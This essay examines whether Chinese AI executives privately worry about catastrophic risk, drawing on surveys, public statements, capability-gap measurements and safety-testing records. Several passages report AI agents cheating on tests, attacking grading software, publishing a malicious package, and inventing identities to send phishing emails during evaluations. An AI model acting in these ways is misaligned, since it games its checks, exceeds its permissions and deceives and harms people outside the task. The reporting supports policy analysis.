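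In April 2024, two researchers affiliated with Peking University surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, China's two most prestigious universities. Of these students, 17% agreed that AI might threaten human existence and 64% disagreed. Asked about the most likely causes of human extinction, they ranked misaligned AI last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. Yet 35% supported a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems, and 43% opposed it.

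Students who said surveillance was the AI risk that concerned them most were probably honest about extinction too, since surveillance is a more delicate worry to share with a stranger in China. It was the most popular answer, even though the students gave their WeChat IDs to receive a small payment, which might have led them to hide their worries.

If the heads of the nine companies resembled these students, only one or two of them would think that AI might threaten human existence, and the rest would have no such concern to hide. This makes sincere low concern quite plausible, but it doesn't show how common it is among executives, whose views could differ from students' in either direction. Executives see unreleased models and internal test results, which might frighten them. But they also stand to become very rich from AI, and people who feared the technology might have chosen other careers.

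AI specialists would be a closer comparison, but the data on them are old. The latest survey of Chinese experts that Fu could find in November 2025 dated from March 2023, before China had released its first chatbot. Most of the experts took a negative view of developing large language models. The Center for Long-Term AI separately asked Chinese students and scholars in AI-related fields about "strong AI", a category that includes AGI and superintelligence. It found that 76% thought strong AI was achievable, but most didn't expect it before 2050. Many of them would presumably give an earlier date now.

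### Doubt as the safe answer

An executive who calls American warnings marketing is repeating what state newspapers print. In late November, Global Times' *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China’s AI* praised public discussion in China as "notably more clear-eyed" than the American debate. An executive who makes the marketing claim could as easily be hiding his fear as stating his real view, so the claim is weak evidence of how worried he is.

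Executives' public confidence that the state could shut down a rogue system is even weaker evidence of what they think. Disagreeing publicly would mean saying that the Party might lose control of something, and few people in China would want to say that, whatever they believed.

Chinese officials warn about loss of control, so an executive who said that no AI could ever escape human control would be contradicting them, which would make the statement more credible. The doubts on record in September were milder than that and came from smaller firms.

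None of the five large developers that CNBC approached called the warnings a sales trick, though doing so would probably have pleased officials, as the Foreign Ministry was already complaining of fearmongering. They may simply dislike answering reporters, and a company with customers abroad might not want to sound careless about safety. But if their leaders were confident that the danger was nonsense, it is slightly surprising that none of them said so. Huawei's Eric Xu did respond that week. *‘Speed up their pace’* (Stan, 2026) reports him saying that Chinese laboratories could not yet perceive the risks, which stops short of calling them imaginary.

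## Distance from the most advanced models

Huawei's Eric Xu suggested that American companies might be noticing dangers that Chinese companies can't see yet, because the American models are more advanced. He told reporters at Huawei's annual conference in Shanghai on 17 September 2026 that the leading American developers have "massive computing power" and that maybe only they know how good their models are. He said Chinese developers might have to "speed up their pace" until they ran into the same risks (Reuters, published in The Standard as *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet to see frontier*). He also wanted a balance between developing AI and managing its risks.

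Xu hedged most of this with "maybe". Some coverage was less careful, and Stan notes that in the New York Post's version, Chinese researchers *must* go faster.

Zilan Qian, the Oxford researcher, made a similar point to the Wall Street Journal that week. According to Mint, she said AI is progressing faster in the United States, so staff at American laboratories may come across "more dangerous things" than their Chinese counterparts do. She added that Chinese researchers don't have the same culture of evaluating how their work affects society. A laboratory can therefore miss a danger either because its models aren't capable enough to show it or because nobody is looking for it, and faster progress would help only with the first problem.

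Unlike Qian, who has no chips to sell, Xu had a business interest in advising others to speed up, since Huawei is China's main domestic supplier of the equipment for training advanced models. But he said that day that Huawei couldn't make enough of this equipment to meet domestic demand, so he hardly needed more orders that autumn. His advice also suited the government, which had rejected the slowdown call that week. Still, he allowed that the Americans might be afraid of something real, and he had no obvious reason to say so unless he believed it.

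### Concern that depends on capability

An executive who doubts the danger and one who agrees with Xu would both say today that their own models don't frighten them. If asked about a model as capable as the best American ones, the doubter would be just as calm, but the one who agrees with Xu would expect to find reasons for worry.

Signs of danger may first appear at a certain level of capability. On Xu's view, American models may have passed that level and Chinese models have not. If so, Chinese executives should talk more about danger as their models improve. Doubters, who think that level is far away or doesn't exist, would need some other reason to change their minds.

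That change would come sooner if the gap narrowed, but the explanation doesn't require the gap to narrow. If Chinese models were always six months behind, they would still pass L six months after the American models did. So we can test the explanation even if China never catches up, provided we know roughly how long the delay is.

Xu's recommendation is harder to defend than his premise. Chinese developers can learn about some of these risks from what American companies publish, and OpenAI had said that same week that it would regularly disclose unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models. Building a more dangerous system to experience the danger firsthand makes sense only if the first experience is mild. Developers can learn from a model that cheats on a test with little harm done, but a swarm that takes over the internet, which is what Amodei fears, would do great damage.

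### How far behind Chinese models are

Executives' own estimates of how far China is behind vary with the audience. It helps a company to describe the gap as large when it is asking for chips and as small when it is talking to investors. In January 2026, leading figures from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu said publicly that China had only a slim chance of catching up, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026). They blamed American export controls on chips, and one analyst suggested that they were lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia's H200 chips. In June, Alibaba Cloud's Chi Zhang told a summit hosted by the Hong Kong stock exchange that China was only "100 days behind" in frontier capabilities, Shen reports.

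Both statements can be true, because the first was about whether China would catch up and the second was about how far behind it was at the time. Chinese models had also improved in the meantime. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* reported in June that Zhipu's latest model had closed the gap with the top American ones, though neither estimate is a measurement.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured the delay for cyber abilities. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with closed models, whose parameters the developer keeps private. For each Chinese model, the testers looked for an earlier closed model that performed about as well and counted the months between the two releases.

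They used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a software vulnerability or breaking a code, ranging in difficulty from novice to expert. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on these tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, so it was four months behind. V4-Pro was five months behind.

The second kind of test was a simulated network that a model had to attack from start to finish without help. One network required 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier, and V4-Pro did worse. AISI considers these results weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than tasks, and a model can stall from poor planning as well as from poor hacking.

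Overall, AISI put the delay at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The institute warns against drawing conclusions about abilities other than hacking. AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* used other organisations' data and gave a broader estimate of four to eight months between open and closed models.

This method estimates how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now, not how long Chinese models will need to reach today's American level. In April, two months before GLM-5.2 came out, two American models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed two of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen. AISI says its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

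A later test suggests that they hadn't done so by the summer. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model was better at offensive hacking than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the leading American models. So "four to seven months" may well understate how far Chinese developers lag in the abilities most relevant to that summer's attacks.

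These comparisons also cover only models that outsiders could test. Xu was talking about what American companies know from their own work, including work on unreleased models. His point about computing power is plausible too. People in the Chinese industry told Graylin and colleagues that Huawei's AI chips were roughly two generations behind the leading international ones. Running a large swarm of agents takes a lot of computing power, so a laboratory short of chips might never see how a swarm behaves, even if one copy of its model were as capable as an American one.

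Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, measures models' risk rather than their distance from the most advanced models. Its monitoring platform tests models from 15 Chinese and American developers and gives them a risk index in each of four areas: hacking, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. The index reflects safeguards as well as ability, so a very capable model can score low. According to *10 key insights*, Concordia's account of its 2025 results, the GPT and Claude families had consistently low indices, while the highest index recorded for loss of control rose 50% in a year.

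Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in August 2026 that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia had launched a new version of its monitoring platform in July, so these figures may not be directly comparable with those from 2025. A model's index can also rise because its safeguards are weak, without the model getting any closer to the most advanced ones. The monitoring is more relevant to Xu's claim that people in China can't perceive the risks, since an outside group with no frontier model of its own can test for many of them and any Chinese executive can read the results.

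### Why a few months' delay is a weak excuse

People have often worried about AI catastrophe without having access to a dangerous model. Sam Altman warned about it in 2015, years before OpenAI had built anything that could do much harm. Chinese scientists who don't run frontier laboratories also take the subject seriously. Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin all sat on the steering committee of the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a research agenda that covers how to assess the risk of losing control and how to ensure people can interrupt an AI system.

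The wider Chinese debate about AI risk also seems to have advanced while Chinese models were still behind. In June 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that China had begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks from frontier AI, when AISI was still measuring a lag of six to ten months. Concordia's founder, Brian Tse, told CNA that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ in how they frame and prioritise them. If he is right, distance from the frontier has not stopped Chinese experts from understanding the danger.

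The delay is also short compared with the time a company needs to prepare. An executive who thinks American models became dangerous in July 2026, and his own are seven months behind, should expect to have a dangerous model by February 2027. He would have to start hiring testers and designing safeguards well before then. If he planned to release the model's parameters, he would have even more reason to hurry, because he couldn't take them back. An executive who expects to stay behind can justify being calm, but the founders of DeepSeek and Z.ai are raising money to build AI that improves itself.

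Chinese models have also begun to misbehave in small ways. During a test in the summer of 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 used an accidental internet connection to find the answers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026). The model cheated without attacking any system, and nobody lost control of anything. But OpenAI's agents were also trying to improve their test results when they attacked the software that graded them, so Moonshot has seen at least a mild form of the same problem.

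### What the American incidents add

Xu could reply that reading about a danger is different from watching it happen in one's own company. Even Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report and had warned about these risks for years, considers this difference important. In February 2026 he told Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026) that some concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". He thought people could no longer be in "total denial" now that there was some empirical evidence.

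The American companies had much more evidence by August. Last Week in AI reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had kept attacking a target after identifying it as real. Anthropic's Mythos 5 concluded that it was in a simulation and published a malicious package on PyPI, a public software library. Meta said that its recently released Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the internet during a test and exploited a weakness at another company.

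Something similar happened in AISI's own tests in late July, when agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, according to Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*. In the worst case, an agent invented identities and sent phishing emails to persuade a programmer to approve malicious code. The programmer refused, and AISI contained the incident within about an hour.

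Most of these incidents involved very recent American models, as expected if Xu is right. But testers spend most of their time on new models, so they would find more incidents there even if older models behaved just as badly. The figure of 17 out of 19 also isn't a rate, because it doesn't account for how many of the 122 runs used each model.

Anthropic's own investigation is better evidence because it compared different models. According to MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026), an earlier version of the model and several models Anthropic had already released showed less misalignment. A company with only the older models might therefore have seen much less to worry about.

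However, Anthropic attributed the behaviour to training as well as capability. It concluded that a model can learn to carry out long sequences of harmful actions if it practises extensively on training tasks that reward cheating. A Chinese laboratory that used similar tasks might therefore produce the same behaviour in a less capable model, while avoiding such tasks might prevent it even in a more capable one. If Anthropic is right, L depends partly on how a company trains its models, and Xu's executives could reach it sooner than the capability gap suggests.

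A company that is behind might also keep quiet simply because it has nothing of its own to report. An American executive can describe what his own model did last month, but a Chinese executive without such an incident would be repeating his competitors' claims, which many of his colleagues think are marketing. He might be somewhat worried and still feel that he had nothing to add.

### Whether concern has grown with capability

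There are some signs that it has. In an internal memo that Bloomberg (2026) saw in July, Tang Jie called safety "the fundamental prerequisite" for any technology powerful enough to alter civilisation. His company, Z.ai, had moved closer to the frontier the month before with the release of GLM-5.2. Concordia AI reported that several Chinese developers also introduced new safeguards in the autumn, including limits on Kimi's help with hacking.

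Political constraint could explain the same timing, because Xi spoke about loss of control in July and executives might have been following him. If they were waiting for permission, Xi's speech gave it to all nine companies at once, and Baidu's leaders had as much reason to speak as Moonshot's. If they were waiting for more capable models, executives at the companies nearest the frontier should have spoken first. Tang's memo fits the second explanation a little better. But Z.ai and Moonshot both declined to comment on the slowdown call in September, although under that explanation they should have had more to say than most.

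Xu's explanation can be better tested once Chinese models can do what the American models did in the July 2026 incidents. Based on AISI's figures, that would be roughly four to seven months after the incidents, between November 2026 and February 2027, or later if Chinese models don't repeat the spring's jumps in hacking ability. If Xu's explanation is right, Chinese companies will then start to describe alarming behaviour in their own tests. If outside testers find such behaviour at that point and the companies' leaders still say nothing about it, their distance from the most advanced models was probably not what kept them quiet.

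## Chinese executives who have spoken about catastrophe

A few people who run or represent Chinese AI companies have talked about what powerful AI might do to society. If the state had banned the subject, we would expect nobody to raise it, or anyone who raised it to suffer for it. But an executive who can warn about unemployment might still not be free to talk about extinction, so it matters exactly what each of them said.

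### Chen Deli in Wuzhen

DeepSeek made its first public appearance in almost a year on 7 November 2025, at the World Internet Conference, which the Chinese government organises in the town of Wuzhen. Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, chaired DeepSeek's session with five other start-ups from Hangzhou. Geopolitechs reports that the other five sent their founders, but DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, sent Chen Deli, a senior researcher.

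Chen was asked about DeepSeek's success and how its open-source approach would help AI progress, according to RTHK's *DeepSeek rep warns of huge job losses as AI improves* (2025), which carries a Reuters report. Although the question invited him to praise DeepSeek, he replied that he was "extremely positive about the technology" but negative about what it could do to society.

He then divided the next twenty years into three periods and gave technology companies a different duty in each. For the first three to five years, people and AI would be in a honeymoon period, and companies should act as "evangelists" who spread the technology. After that, AI would begin to replace some workers, and companies should become "whistle-blowers". In ten to twenty years, AI might be doing most human work and the social order might be breaking down, so companies would have to be "guardians" who keep people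 safe and help build a new social framework.

Chen was warning about jobs. Reuters described him as pessimistic about AI's future impact on humanity, but neither account reports him mentioning extinction, weapons or a system that people cannot shut down. His remark about keeping people safe comes closest to a warning of catastrophe, but he was talking about the effects of mass unemployment.

Chen said that in earlier industrial revolutions, people invented tools and remained the only intelligent beings involved. AI, he said, could become an independent intelligence and might surpass the human intellect, so it might not create enough new jobs to replace those it destroys. People who fear a loss of control start from much the same premise, but they argue that such an intelligence might not do what we want. Chen either didn't draw that conclusion or didn't share it with the conference.

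Fear of the authorities poorly explains why he stopped there. The AI Safety Governance Framework already covered loss of control. According to NDTV's *Explained*, an expert commentary on the internet regulator's website later explained that the framework's principle on loss of control was meant to guard against risks to human survival. Unemployment was the more delicate subject. Thorbecke (2025), in *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse*, called it a topic that Beijing "has spent years trying to bury".

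So Chen talked about unemployment, a subject officials liked less, and left out rogue machines, which they had begun to discuss themselves. The simplest explanation is that unemployment worried him more. He may also have thought that an audience of officials and entrepreneurs would take a forecast about jobs more seriously than one about rogue machines.

Chen faced no visible consequences afterwards. In April 2026, CafeF's *Bí ẩn DeepSeek* described him as still a senior researcher and increasingly the company's public face. When DeepSeek released its V4 model that month, he posted on X to celebrate "484 days" of work. The company's research and engineering team had grown from 212 people to 270 since early December. Chen's remarks can't have caused Liang to drop out of public view, because Liang's last appearance, a meeting with Xi Jinping in February 2025, was nine months before Chen spoke.

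Chen doesn't run DeepSeek, and we can't assume that Liang, its founder, shares his pessimism. But Liang chose him for a rare public appearance and kept him in public view afterwards, which suggests that Liang at least didn't mind Chen's views.

### Kai-Fu Lee's proposal

Kai-Fu Lee, a former president of Google China who launched the start-up 01.AI in July 2023, is a clearer case of a founder who talked about the safety of advanced AI. In late November of that year, he proposed that at least a fifth of AI researchers should work on safety, according to Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024). Zhang Ya-Qin, a former Baidu executive who had moved to Tsinghua University, called for 10% of capital to go to safety.

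Lee had previously concentrated on deepfakes and bias. Sixth Tone presents his proposal as a sign that Chinese industry leaders were starting to take seriously the problem of controlling AI that is smarter than people. But it doesn't quote him on extinction, and a fifth of researchers could also work on hallucinations and data leaks. His proposal therefore shows concern about risk in general, and perhaps about loss of control.

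Still, a start-up that followed Lee's suggestion and moved a fifth of its researchers to safety would have fewer people working on its next model. He made the suggestion when he had investors to please and a product to sell, and the application-first explanation implies that a founder in that position would keep quiet. The article doesn't discuss whether he applied the ratio to his own company.

He also spoke almost a year before the first version of the framework mentioned loss of control. But he wasn't far ahead of the government, because China had signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety at a British summit earlier that month. And Sixth Tone, which held him up as a good example, is state-owned.

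01.AI, a small company facing much richer competitors, gave up training very large models in early 2025 for commercial reasons. There is no sign that Lee's remarks had anything to do with the decision.

### Liang Wenfeng's singularity

Liang is a useful comparison because, in his closed meeting with investors in May 2026, he described the technology that Amodei fears without calling it frightening. In *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, an article for the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily, 李 and 温 (2026) report that institutions that had invested in DeepSeek vouched for the leaked record. The business site Huxiu, which published a longer text, warned that software had transcribed and tidied it without marking the speakers. Such software can get a name or a number wrong, but it is unlikely to have removed a whole discussion of danger.

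Liang compared the development of AI to a staircase. The previous year's step was chain of thought, in which a model reasons in writing before it answers, and the current one was agents. Next would come continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its initial training. That could lead to a "singularity", when the model can do everything people can, including the research needed to build its successor. Robots that do housework and look after the elderly would come last. He called this sequence a conjecture.

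Liang thus treats recursive self-improvement, which alarms Amodei, as a stage on the way to household robots.

He talked a good deal about restraint and called it DeepSeek's core strategy, by which he meant restraint in seeking profit. DeepSeek prices its service to recover the cost of its hardware in ten months, although he thought it could charge more, and it chose not to fight ByteDance for users. He showed no such restraint about the size of models, saying that DeepSeek would spare no effort to increase it and that only a lack of computing power was holding the company back.

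Liang's plans for releasing models are better evidence of what he believes. He told the investors that DeepSeek would probably keep its most advanced models open-source, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. Someone who feared losing control of a self-improving model would be unlikely to plan on releasing it publicly. Openness may help defenders, and NDTV notes that Chinese developers promote open-weight models partly because security teams can inspect and modify them. But that argument concerns hacking and is much less reassuring about a model that can build its own successor. Liang might also change his mind when he has such a model.

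The meeting didn't put off investors. By July, DeepSeek had completed its first funding round at a valuation of about $52 billion. If anything he said caused the company trouble before it suspended the next round, it was apparently his remarks about rivalry with the United States.

### How close the statements come to catastrophe

These statements are hard to classify because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. According to Sixth Tone, it can refer to keeping AI under human control, censoring a model's output, or protecting the model from hackers. An executive who promises to put *anquan* first may mean any of these, and the translation usually hides the ambiguity.

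The table starts with the statements that come closest to discussing catastrophe. It includes two from earlier in 2026, by Tang Jie of Z.ai and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot.

| Speaker | Date and audience | What he said | Kind of concern | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang Jie, founder of Z.ai | July 2026, memo to staff | Safety is the "fundamental prerequisite" for technology that could alter civilisation | Risk in general, on a very large scale | Z.ai announced a $5 billion fundraising in September |
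| Kai-Fu Lee, founder of 01.AI | November 2023, in public | At least a fifth of AI researchers should work on safety | Risk in general | 01.AI stopped training very large models, apparently for commercial reasons |
| Yang Zhilin, chief executive of Moonshot | January 2026, industry summit in Beijing | Fear must not stop progress towards AGI | Acknowledges fear without naming a danger | Moonshot raised money at a valuation of about $50 billion |
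| Chen Deli, senior researcher at DeepSeek | November 2025, government conference in Wuzhen | AI may take over most work within 10 to 20 years | Jobs and social order | He became the company's public face |
| Liang Wenfeng, founder of DeepSeek | May 2026, closed meeting with investors | AI may learn to build its own successors | None | DeepSeek completed its first funding round |

None of these five statements mentions extinction or a loss of control, not even the one by Eric Xu of Huawei, who allowed that American companies might be seeing real risks. Other executives may well have gone further in Chinese interviews that attracted no attention abroad. But judging by these cases, Chinese executives seem more willing to say that AI needs care than to say what would happen without it.

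Tang's statement is the strongest, but he made it while explaining to his staff how Z.ai would go ahead with self-improving AI. Amodei also warns about frontier models while his company builds them.

When Yang quoted his own model on the need to overcome fear, he accepted that some people find AGI frightening, and perhaps that they have reason to. The remark doesn't necessarily mean he doubts the danger. He may think it quite serious and still consider AGI worth the risk.

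Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who writes the ChinAI newsletter, suggests a reason these statements are so general. He told Sixth Tone that people in the industry may worry that talking about safety problems reveals something about their own company's capabilities. A founder who described how his unreleased model had deceived its testers would be telling competitors how advanced it was. This motive is commercial rather than political, and it applies to American companies too. It can explain why executives give no details of their own tests, but not why they say nothing about a danger that is well known in the field.

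### Open statements and their signatories

An executive can express concern at little risk by signing an open statement, because somebody else has written it and hundreds of others have signed it. The best-known one, the Statement on AI Risk of May 2023, states in a single sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and Amodei signed it. The best-known Chinese signatories were scientists, including Zeng Yi and Zhang Ya-Qin, rather than the heads of today's leading developers.

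The date makes the missing signatures weaker evidence. In May 2023 DeepSeek and 01.AI had not yet been launched and Moonshot was only a few months old, so their founders were not obvious people for an American organisation to approach, and who signed depends partly on who was asked. Baidu and Alibaba already had prominent leaders and chatbots, so the absence of their leaders' names would mean a little more.

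A second statement, in October 2025, went much further, calling for a halt to the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it could be done safely and the public supported it. China Daily describes it as an open letter calling for a temporary "prohibition" and says that some scientists, including AI pioneers, supported it. A company head who signed would have been asking the authorities to stop his own research. Neither Altman nor Amodei signed it, so a Chinese executive who didn't sign acted no differently from them.

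Chinese academics have signed such appeals. In November 2023 Andrew Yao and Xue Lan joined a group calling for a third of all AI research funding to go to safety, Sixth Tone reports. Like the executives, they live under the Chinese state, and they are well connected to it. If signing an appeal about AI risk were dangerous for everyone in China, they presumably would not have signed. Executives have more to lose, however, because unlike professors they need approval to release products or sell shares.

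Zhang Ya-Qin left Baidu in 2019 and has since warned about AI from Tsinghua, which is roughly what the constraint explanation predicts of people who leave a company. But language models hardly worried anyone in 2019, so he could easily have formed his view after he left. At a university, he also has time to talk about the subject and gets credit for doing so. To distinguish these possibilities, we would need someone who ran a company that trained large language models, said nothing about catastrophe while there, and then spoke up soon after leaving.

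### Who can afford to speak

Nobody seems to have punished Lee or Chen, so the state evidently doesn't punish every industry figure who voices concern about AI. Their cases don't show that speaking is safe for others, because those who speak may have the least to fear.

Suppose ten executives are all worried about catastrophe. Four are in favour with officials and face a 2% chance of punishment if they voice this worry, while the other six face a 40% chance. If each speaks only when the chance is below 10%, only the first four will. The chance that none of the four is punished is 0.98⁴, or about 92%, so an outsider will probably see four warnings and no punishments, even though the average risk of punishment for speaking is about 25% across all ten.

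Two cases would be too few even without this problem. If Lee and Chen had each faced an even chance of punishment, there would still have been a one-in-four chance that both escaped it. Some punishments also leave no public record, such as a phone call from an official advising a founder to stick to his products. Chen did go on representing DeepSeek, which is some evidence that he wasn't punished privately.

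Chen and Lee might have felt safe speaking publicly. According to RTHK, Beijing had made DeepSeek a symbol of China's technological strength and its resilience against American sanctions. Disciplining Chen, a DeepSeek researcher, for something he said at the government's own conference would have been embarrassing. But the company's fame might also have put him at greater risk, since it gave him a larger audience than a researcher from a smaller firm would have had. Lee was well known abroad long before he founded 01.AI, and he could have gone back to investing if the start-up had run into trouble.

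The speakers may also have chosen remarks they knew to be acceptable. Brian Tse of Concordia AI said on The Cognitive Revolution podcast (*Chinese AI*) that the technology and policy worlds are "quite intertwined" in Chinese cities, much more so than in Silicon Valley and Washington. He thought this might produce more coherent views on policy. It probably also lets a well-connected founder find out how officials would react before he speaks. If so, punishments would be rare even if the state were harsh, because people would rarely misjudge what they could say.

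If executives are free to speak but most aren't worried, the few who speak will be the unusually worried ones, whereas under constraint they will be the unusually well protected ones. Liang was probably as well protected as anyone in the industry, because he had met Xi in person and controlled his company. If protection were all that executives needed to speak, he should have been among the first to warn about catastrophe, but he didn't do so even behind closed doors.

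A warning from a more exposed company would be more informative. Z.ai is a good candidate because it depends on both public shareholders and regulators. It also had an unusually good opportunity to speak in September. NDTV reports that Hugging Face had used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to analyse the July attack by OpenAI's agents because more tightly restricted American models were less useful. Z.ai could have discussed runaway agents as the maker of a tool that helped investigate them, without endorsing any of Amodei's proposals, but it declined to comment.

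If Tang Jie publicly described how one of his own models had resisted its operators, and the next GLM model still came out on schedule, that would be much better evidence of freedom to speak than anything Chen said in Wuzhen.

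## What Chinese AI companies do about catastrophic risk

Describing such a model in public would be risky for Tang Jie, but telling his engineers to look for one would carry almost no risk. To find out whether a model could attack a computer network, testers put it in an isolated environment and ask it to break into a simulated target. To learn whether it could help make a biological weapon, they ask it to solve the laboratory problems that most amateurs can't solve. To study loss of control, they might give it a task, order it to stop halfway and see whether it does. A company can run these tests without taking a position on Amodei's proposals or telling outsiders.

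A company's actions are better evidence of what its executives believe about catastrophic risk than their public statements are. Testing for such risks takes staff and computing power that could go into the next product, so a company has little reason to do it unless its leaders take the danger seriously or a regulator or customer asks for it.

A company could test its models diligently and still have political reasons to publish little about the results. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* describes a public list of software vulnerabilities that Z.ai found with its GLM-5.3 model. Z.ai said the list contained only flaws that were already public, but later took it down and now says it will publish future findings through state databases. Chinese rules also require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to the public.

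### How many results companies publish

Concordia AI found that only five of China's ten leading AI companies reported results of safety evaluations between June 2025 and May 2026, according to NDTV. Such evaluations can test for dangerous abilities or measure how often a chatbot produces insults. NDTV doesn't report which kinds Concordia counted or how many of the five companies tested for catastrophic risks.

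Concordia's 2025 report counted three companies out of thirteen. The share seems to have more than doubled, from 23% to 50%, but the two groups differ in size. Dropping three companies that had reported nothing would by itself raise the share to 30%. The improvement could be as small as two more companies. A company is also counted whether it has published one result or twenty.

In October 2026 the American research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine Chinese developers, including the smaller StepFun but not Huawei, had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Only 31 (3.6%) had a published safety result, and just nine had one by launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

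SemiAnalysis counted a result only if it concerned a named model and gave a figure or a substantive finding on a subject such as harmful output, privacy, dangerous abilities or resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). It ignored general assurances that a company had trained or tested a model for safety. DeepSeek's public statement that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks, which Arab48 cites, would not count.

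The 3.6% figure makes the companies look somewhat worse than they are. SemiAnalysis didn't count a model's variants as tested when only the flagship was, so a company that released a model in ten sizes and published tests of only the largest would score 10%. The period also begins in 2021, when there was much less reason to test a language model for dangerous abilities. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies.

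It also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests of dangerous abilities in all three of hacking, biology and loss of control. This finding is more relevant to catastrophic risk and doesn't depend on how one counts variants. Some of the five companies in Concordia's count may have published tests in one or two of these areas.

### Why they publish so little

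Chinese law doesn't require companies to test whether a model could help make chemical or biological weapons, NDTV notes. The tests a company must pass to register a model cover content, discrimination and other domestic concerns, according to Concordia AI's review of 2024. The regulator could add a requirement to test for catastrophic risks fairly easily. In a talk, *AI Policy in China*, Concordia's Kwan Yee Ng pointed out that officials could extend the existing self-assessments to frontier risks if they became concerned about them.

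The lack of a legal duty to test for catastrophic risks explains why companies don't test for them only if executives also have little concern about those risks, although the two are often presented as alternative explanations. An executive who expected his model to help terrorists would be unlikely to wait for a regulator to require tests. The law can explain why an unworried company tests for political content but not for pathogen risks, as we would expect if laboratories treat safety as compliance.

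Scarce computing power is a better excuse, but mainly for skipping tests that use large swarms of agents. Simpler tests need far less computing power than training a model. Concordia AI tests other developers' models for biological and chemical risks without Alibaba's data centres, so Alibaba could run such tests too.

Chinese AI companies' general secrecy is a stronger reason than their shortage of chips to doubt that a lack of published safety results shows low concern. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on how much they disclose about their models, gave DeepSeek 32 points out of 100 and Alibaba 26. Companies that disclose so little in general would probably publish few safety results even if they had them.

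Fear of the state is a weak explanation for not publishing results, at least when they contain no new software vulnerabilities. The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, working with Concordia, published its own evaluations of frontier risks in July 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that in February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, also added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its safety benchmark.

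CAICT may also let companies test their models with little publicity. According to ChinAI, it invites companies to register their models and issues certificates. It has usually published its results without naming the companies. But the categories it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark, and Concordia couldn't tell when CAICT would test for the frontier risks. A few months earlier, CAICT had ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority in a report summarised in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. The same report found that most of the coding models tested lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for hacking. Companies and their state testers seem to have had similar priorities then.

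The companies also know about the foreign debate. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, one large Chinese technology company runs an AI agent that reads American discussions of AI safety every day and writes a report. A company might do this out of concern, or just to keep track of its competitors and the regulations it might face.

The evidence is thin, but it somewhat favours low concern over hidden alarm. Industry leaders seem to rank catastrophic risk below their next release. Evidence of private safety tests could overturn that judgment, and a former safety engineer's account of them would be more useful than another count of published documents.

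### What became of the pledges

Chinese AI companies have promised to do more about catastrophic risk than they have shown they are doing. In May 2024, Zhipu, now Z.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Signatories promised that by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, they would publish a framework setting out the level at which they would consider severe risks intolerable and how they would keep their models below it.

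METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI in March 2025 among the companies that had agreed to the commitments but had not published a framework. The list also included France's Mistral and America's Nvidia, so Chinese companies were not the only ones to miss the deadline. AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments by October 2025. According to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*, Z.ai still had no public framework that December, although it had indicated that it was developing a plan for existential risk.

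In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies endorsed a domestic set of AI Safety Commitments led by CAICT (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #19*, 2025). Singer (2025), of Carnegie, saw in the commitments a surprising consensus with Western developers. Companies reaffirmed them at the Shanghai conference in July 2025, with slightly more emphasis on preventing frontier risks, but DeepSeek was not among them. Another 13 companies signed commitments on the safety of agents in February 2026.

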